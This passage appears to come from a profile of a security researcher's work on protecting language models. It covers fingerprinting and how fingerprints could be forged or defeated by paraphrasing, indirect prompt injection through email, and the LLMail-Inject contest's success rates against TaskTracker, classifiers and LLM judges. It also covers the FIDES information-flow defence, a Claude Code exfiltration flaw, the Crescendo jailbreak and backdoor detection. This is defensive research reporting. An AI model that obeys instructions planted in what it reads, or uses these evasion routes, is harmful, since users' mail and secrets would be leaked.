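5. In a dispute, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can recompute the answers and put the questions to the suspect model. Two correct answers out of ten count as proof.

Without the hash, a cheat could ask somebody else's model ten unusual questions, write down the replies and claim to have planted them. The hash prevents this by determining which answers the claimant must use. Changing one question also changes the answers assigned to all the others. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all ten answers at (1/256)^10, which is practically zero. They estimate that an unrelated model would pass the two-answer test about once in 22,000 attempts.

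But the two-answer threshold seems to leave a way to cheat. A forger could find ten questions that the model already answers with phrases on the list, then keep changing an unused phrase and recalculating the hashes until two answers match. Each answer has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, so this would take about 1,500 tries on average, which is trivial for a computer. Requiring more matches, or making owners register their questions and answers before release, would make forgery much harder.

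The fingerprint survives further training fairly well. Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned fingerprinted versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and counted how many queries the owner would then need for a 99 per cent chance of two correct answers. After the instruction-following version was trained on medical conversations, the owner would need at most 2 queries with ordinary questions and 25 with random ones. After two rounds of training on the base version, the owner would need at most 35 queries with ordinary questions and 6 with random ones, though the worst case after the first round alone was 270. The researchers conclude that random questions last better, but their results for the instruction-following version show the opposite.

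A thief can also give the model standing instructions, such as to answer everything like a pirate. These instructions defeated fingerprints that were not designed to withstand them. Russinovich and colleagues trained the model to ignore such instructions when it receives a secret question. The average probability of the right answer then stayed above 99 per cent for random questions and was 83 per cent for ordinary ones. An older fingerprinting method fell below 4 per cent when the model was told only to be courteous.

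Paraphrasing the model's replies works better for the thief. When GPT-4o paraphrased every reply, only two of the ten fingerprints survived, just enough to meet the threshold. But this is expensive, and a thief with a good enough paraphrasing model might as well use it instead of the stolen one.

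## Protecting language models and agents from malicious input

Salem's recent work is mostly about two ways of misusing LLMs and the products that companies build on them. One is the jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. The other is indirect prompt injection, in which someone else attacks the user through text that the LLM reads while working for that user. Salem, Russinovich, Zanella-Béguelin and Yonatan Zunger discuss both in "The Price of Intelligence", an article in the September 2025 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. In *AI Research*, an annotated list of his papers, Russinovich presents the article as a practitioner's view of risks inherent in deploying LLMs.

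### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose Alex asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one from a stranger contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to end with a pancake recipe. If the summary ends with the recipe, the injection has worked. The recipe is harmless, but an assistant that can send email might just as easily have followed an instruction to forward Alex's other messages.

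The LLM has no reliable way to tell an order from material it should only summarise. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024), which Salem co-wrote, compares the problem to one in ordinary computer security. Some operating systems don't let a program run code from memory it can also write to, so that nobody can pass off data as code. LLMs have no such barrier. By this standard, even the pancake recipe is a security failure, because an LLM should never follow orders in a stranger's email, even harmless ones.

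Microsoft (2025) says indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. Salem has worked on detecting planted instructions before an LLM acts on them. He has also worked on limiting what an agent may do after reading outside text, an approach that assumes some instructions will get through.

### Detecting injections with TaskTracker

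TaskTracker, the method in *Get my drift?*, detects planted instructions by measuring changes in an LLM's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. Most detectors examine the suspicious text itself. TaskTracker records the activations after the LLM has read the user's request and again after it has also read the outside text, such as an email, then subtracts one set from the other. If the outside text contains a planted instruction, it adds a task rather than just information, and this shifts the activations in a way that a very simple classifier can recognise.

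To train the classifier, the researchers inserted extra tasks, such as trivia questions, into paragraphs from a reading-comprehension data set. They left jailbreaks and malicious requests out of the training data, then tested the classifier on both. Its AUC was above 0.99 with each of six LLMs, better than two existing detectors that use only text. The method requires no changes to the LLM, but it does require access to the model's activations, which black-box access does not provide.

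These results come from attacks not designed to get past TaskTracker. Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it, and Salem and his colleagues set up the LLMail-Inject contest to find out how much that matters.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The contest simulated an email assistant with a mailbox and a tool for sending messages. Participants wrote an email to the assistant's user to try to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the last of the four levels, the message also had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose email because attacks through it have been shown to work on real products, and they cite a vulnerability that Microsoft recorded in 2025 in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant.

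Participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they were told how far each attempt got, and there was no penalty for failing. The first phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase from 13 March to 17 April. Across both phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct prompts.

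The contest tested three kinds of detector. One was a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products, another was TaskTracker, and the third was an LLM judge, meaning an LLM with instructions to look for injections. Afterwards, the organisers ran the detectors on every attack that had successfully made the assistant use its email tool, including attacks the original defence had caught:

| Detector | Share of first-phase attacks detected | Share of second-phase attacks detected | Average failed attempts before a team's first success (first phase) |
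|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, two versions | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 89 |
| TaskTracker, three versions | 76% to 95% | 90% to 99.8% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

The text classifier did worst, perhaps because many of the attacks read like ordinary work email. Real emails often contain instructions, such as a colleague's request for a file, and it is hard to determine from the text alone who should carry them out. The same problem could cause false alarms. None of the detectors raised any on the organisers' ordinary emails, but those were synthetic, and a real mailbox would be a harder test.

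An attacker can keep trying, which makes even the LLM judge's 99.4 per cent less reassuring. Fewer than 1 per cent of first-phase submissions succeeded completely. But at the level that required the profit forecast, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 per cent of the teams that attacked the text classifier eventually beat it. The figure was 44 per cent for TaskTracker and 32 per cent for the LLM judge. About 17 per cent of teams beat all the defences at once, including spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the LLM not to follow instructions in it.

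Combining the defences helped partly because attacks that evaded detection tended to be worse at making the assistant follow their instructions. In the first phase, the assistant used its email tool in response to about 19 per cent of the attacks that the defences detected, but only 4 per cent of those they missed. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. The organisers had changed the detectors, the assistant's instructions and several other things at once, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

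The attacks also worked on models that weren't in the contest. When the organisers replayed them, the attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time against GPT-5 mini and 32 per cent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. On earlier benchmarks, which mostly use a few hundred attacks built from templates, attacks had succeeded against SecAlign less than 5 per cent of the time. The contest attacks succeeded 23 per cent of the time against GPT-5 with extra reasoning, compared with at most 0.2 per cent for attacks in earlier tests of agents.

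Newer models seem to resist these attacks better. The organisers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest, without refining any that failed. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. An attacker who kept refining them would probably succeed more often. Nearly all the contest's data also concerns a single goal, making an assistant send an email.

### Limiting an agent's actions with FIDES

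*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other organisations, argues that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. It recommends treating the LLM as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules outside it, much as an operating system restricts programs. FIDES, which Salem and eight Microsoft colleagues introduced in May 2025, works this way. Salem, Köpf and others had used information-flow control in their 2023 paper, and FIDES applies it to agents.

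Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Priya. Alex and Priya both received all three. One is from Marco, an outsider, who has planted an instruction to send the summary to him too. With FIDES, the agent would proceed like this:

1. FIDES treats Alex's request as trusted. It labels the text of the emails untrusted, because outsiders can write to Alex, and records who may read each one. Alex, Priya and Marco may read Marco's email, but only Alex and Priya may read the other two.
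2. Adding the emails to the conversation would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES instead stores them in variables and shows the main LLM only the variables' names.
3. The main LLM asks a second, isolated LLM to summarise what is in the variables. The isolated LLM has no tools, so it can't send anything even if it follows Marco's instruction.
4. FIDES puts the summary in a new variable and combines the labels. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is, and only people who may read every source may read it: {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex, Priya}.
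5. The main LLM asks to send an email to Priya, giving the name of the new variable in place of the text.
6. An ordinary program checks the request against a policy. The choice of tool and recipient must come from a trusted conversation, and the recipient must have permission to read the text. Both conditions hold, so the program inserts the summary and sends the email.

If the main LLM had read Marco's email directly, the conversation would have become untrusted and the policy would have blocked the agent from sending any email, even the one Alex wanted. The policy check provides the security, and the variables let the agent keep working after it fetches untrusted text.

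Marco can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the isolated LLM to leave it blank. A stricter policy could also require the text of the email to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send Priya any summary of outside mail.

Some tasks require the main LLM to learn something from the emails. If Alex wants a calendar entry whenever somebody asks for a meeting, the agent has to know whether anybody did. FIDES can restrict the isolated LLM's answer to yes or no and show the main LLM only that answer. An attacker might turn a no into a yes, but can't fit a new instruction into the answer. The agent's behaviour can still leak a little information, since anyone who can see whether it creates an entry can work out the answer. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

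### How well FIDES works

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. They compared it with a basic agent that puts everything it reads straight into the conversation. These are the results with GPT-4o, where task completion is the average over the four settings when nobody is attacking:

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
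|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policies | 152 | 84% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 50% |

With policies on, both agents stopped every injection, but FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and used the variables better. FIDES improves on simple blocking, but with GPT-4o and policies on, it still completed 34 points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

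Some of that loss is unavoidable. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks because it can't distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Other failures were mistakes by GPT-4o, such as mixing up variable names, and should become rarer as models improve.

The figure of zero successful injections against FIDES with policies on depends on manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers checked them by hand and decided that none was a real injection. Across all the agents they tested, the cases they reclassified included tool calls that the policy had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the agent's text.

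More importantly, AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added their own. They marked as untrusted every type of data that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. The test therefore shows that FIDES works when the labels are right, but doesn't measure how often developers would get them right. Even Alex's emails could be mislabeled, because FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to work out who may read it, and somebody may have shared it more widely.

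Even a program that enforces a security policy perfectly won't stop an attack that the policy mistakenly allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. It mistakenly allowed one such command without approval, so an attacker could leak secrets by planting an instruction to run it.

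FIDES also treats the user's messages as trustworthy, including any text the user pastes in from a stranger's email.

Some other defences have the agent's own LLM write the policy for each task, which saves developers work but creates another weak point. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several of these defences with 15 open models, most of them small. With one defence, Progent, the policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CapLite instead derives its rules from the tools' descriptions and lets the agent change something only if the user's request names the recipient, amount or object involved. It stopped every attack in 13,935 AgentDojo trials. But a rule that strict would presumably block Alex's calendar entries, since the details of each meeting come from the emails.

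### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports and can read private files. If an instruction in a bug report leads the agent to open a file of passwords, the conversation becomes private, and the policy stops the agent from posting a public comment. Developers can choose to require a person's approval instead of blocking the action.

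By default, the released version treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label one tool can let an injection through. Microsoft acknowledges this and asked developers whether stricter defaults would be worth the inconvenience. Another limitation is that once the main LLM has read untrusted text directly, the conversation normally stays untrusted until the task ends, even if the text no longer matters. A 2024 paper that Salem co-wrote on a related problem proposed identifying the parts of a conversation that influence an LLM's answer and labelling the answer according to those parts alone. FIDES could use that technique, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

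Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature. A later, undated Microsoft article, *Information-flow control*, describes it as one of several prototypes. Another prototype, in the terminal coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI, is off by default and covers only some tools. The article names six of the other FIDES authors as contributors, but not Salem. He also isn't an author of *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up by many of the same people. He therefore seems to have contributed to FIDES mainly through the original research.

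### Jailbreaks and backdoors

FIDES trusts the user, so it isn't designed to stop jailbreaks, which Salem has studied mostly with Russinovich. Their 2024 paper with Ronen Eldan on the Crescendo jailbreak showed that developers need to test an LLM's safety over whole conversations, not just on single prompts. *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, which they wrote with three others in September 2026, extends the point to many separate exchanges, where refusing individual requests may not be enough to prevent misuse.

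Salem has also returned to backdoors with *SpecGuard*, another September 2026 paper, written with Rui Wen and three others. It presents a way to detect when an input has set off a backdoor in an LLM. To save time, companies often have a small model draft the next few words and let the large one accept or reject them. SpecGuard uses the pattern of acceptances to spot the backdoor. The large model produces that information anyway, so the check requires no extra computation from the model, according to Russinovich.
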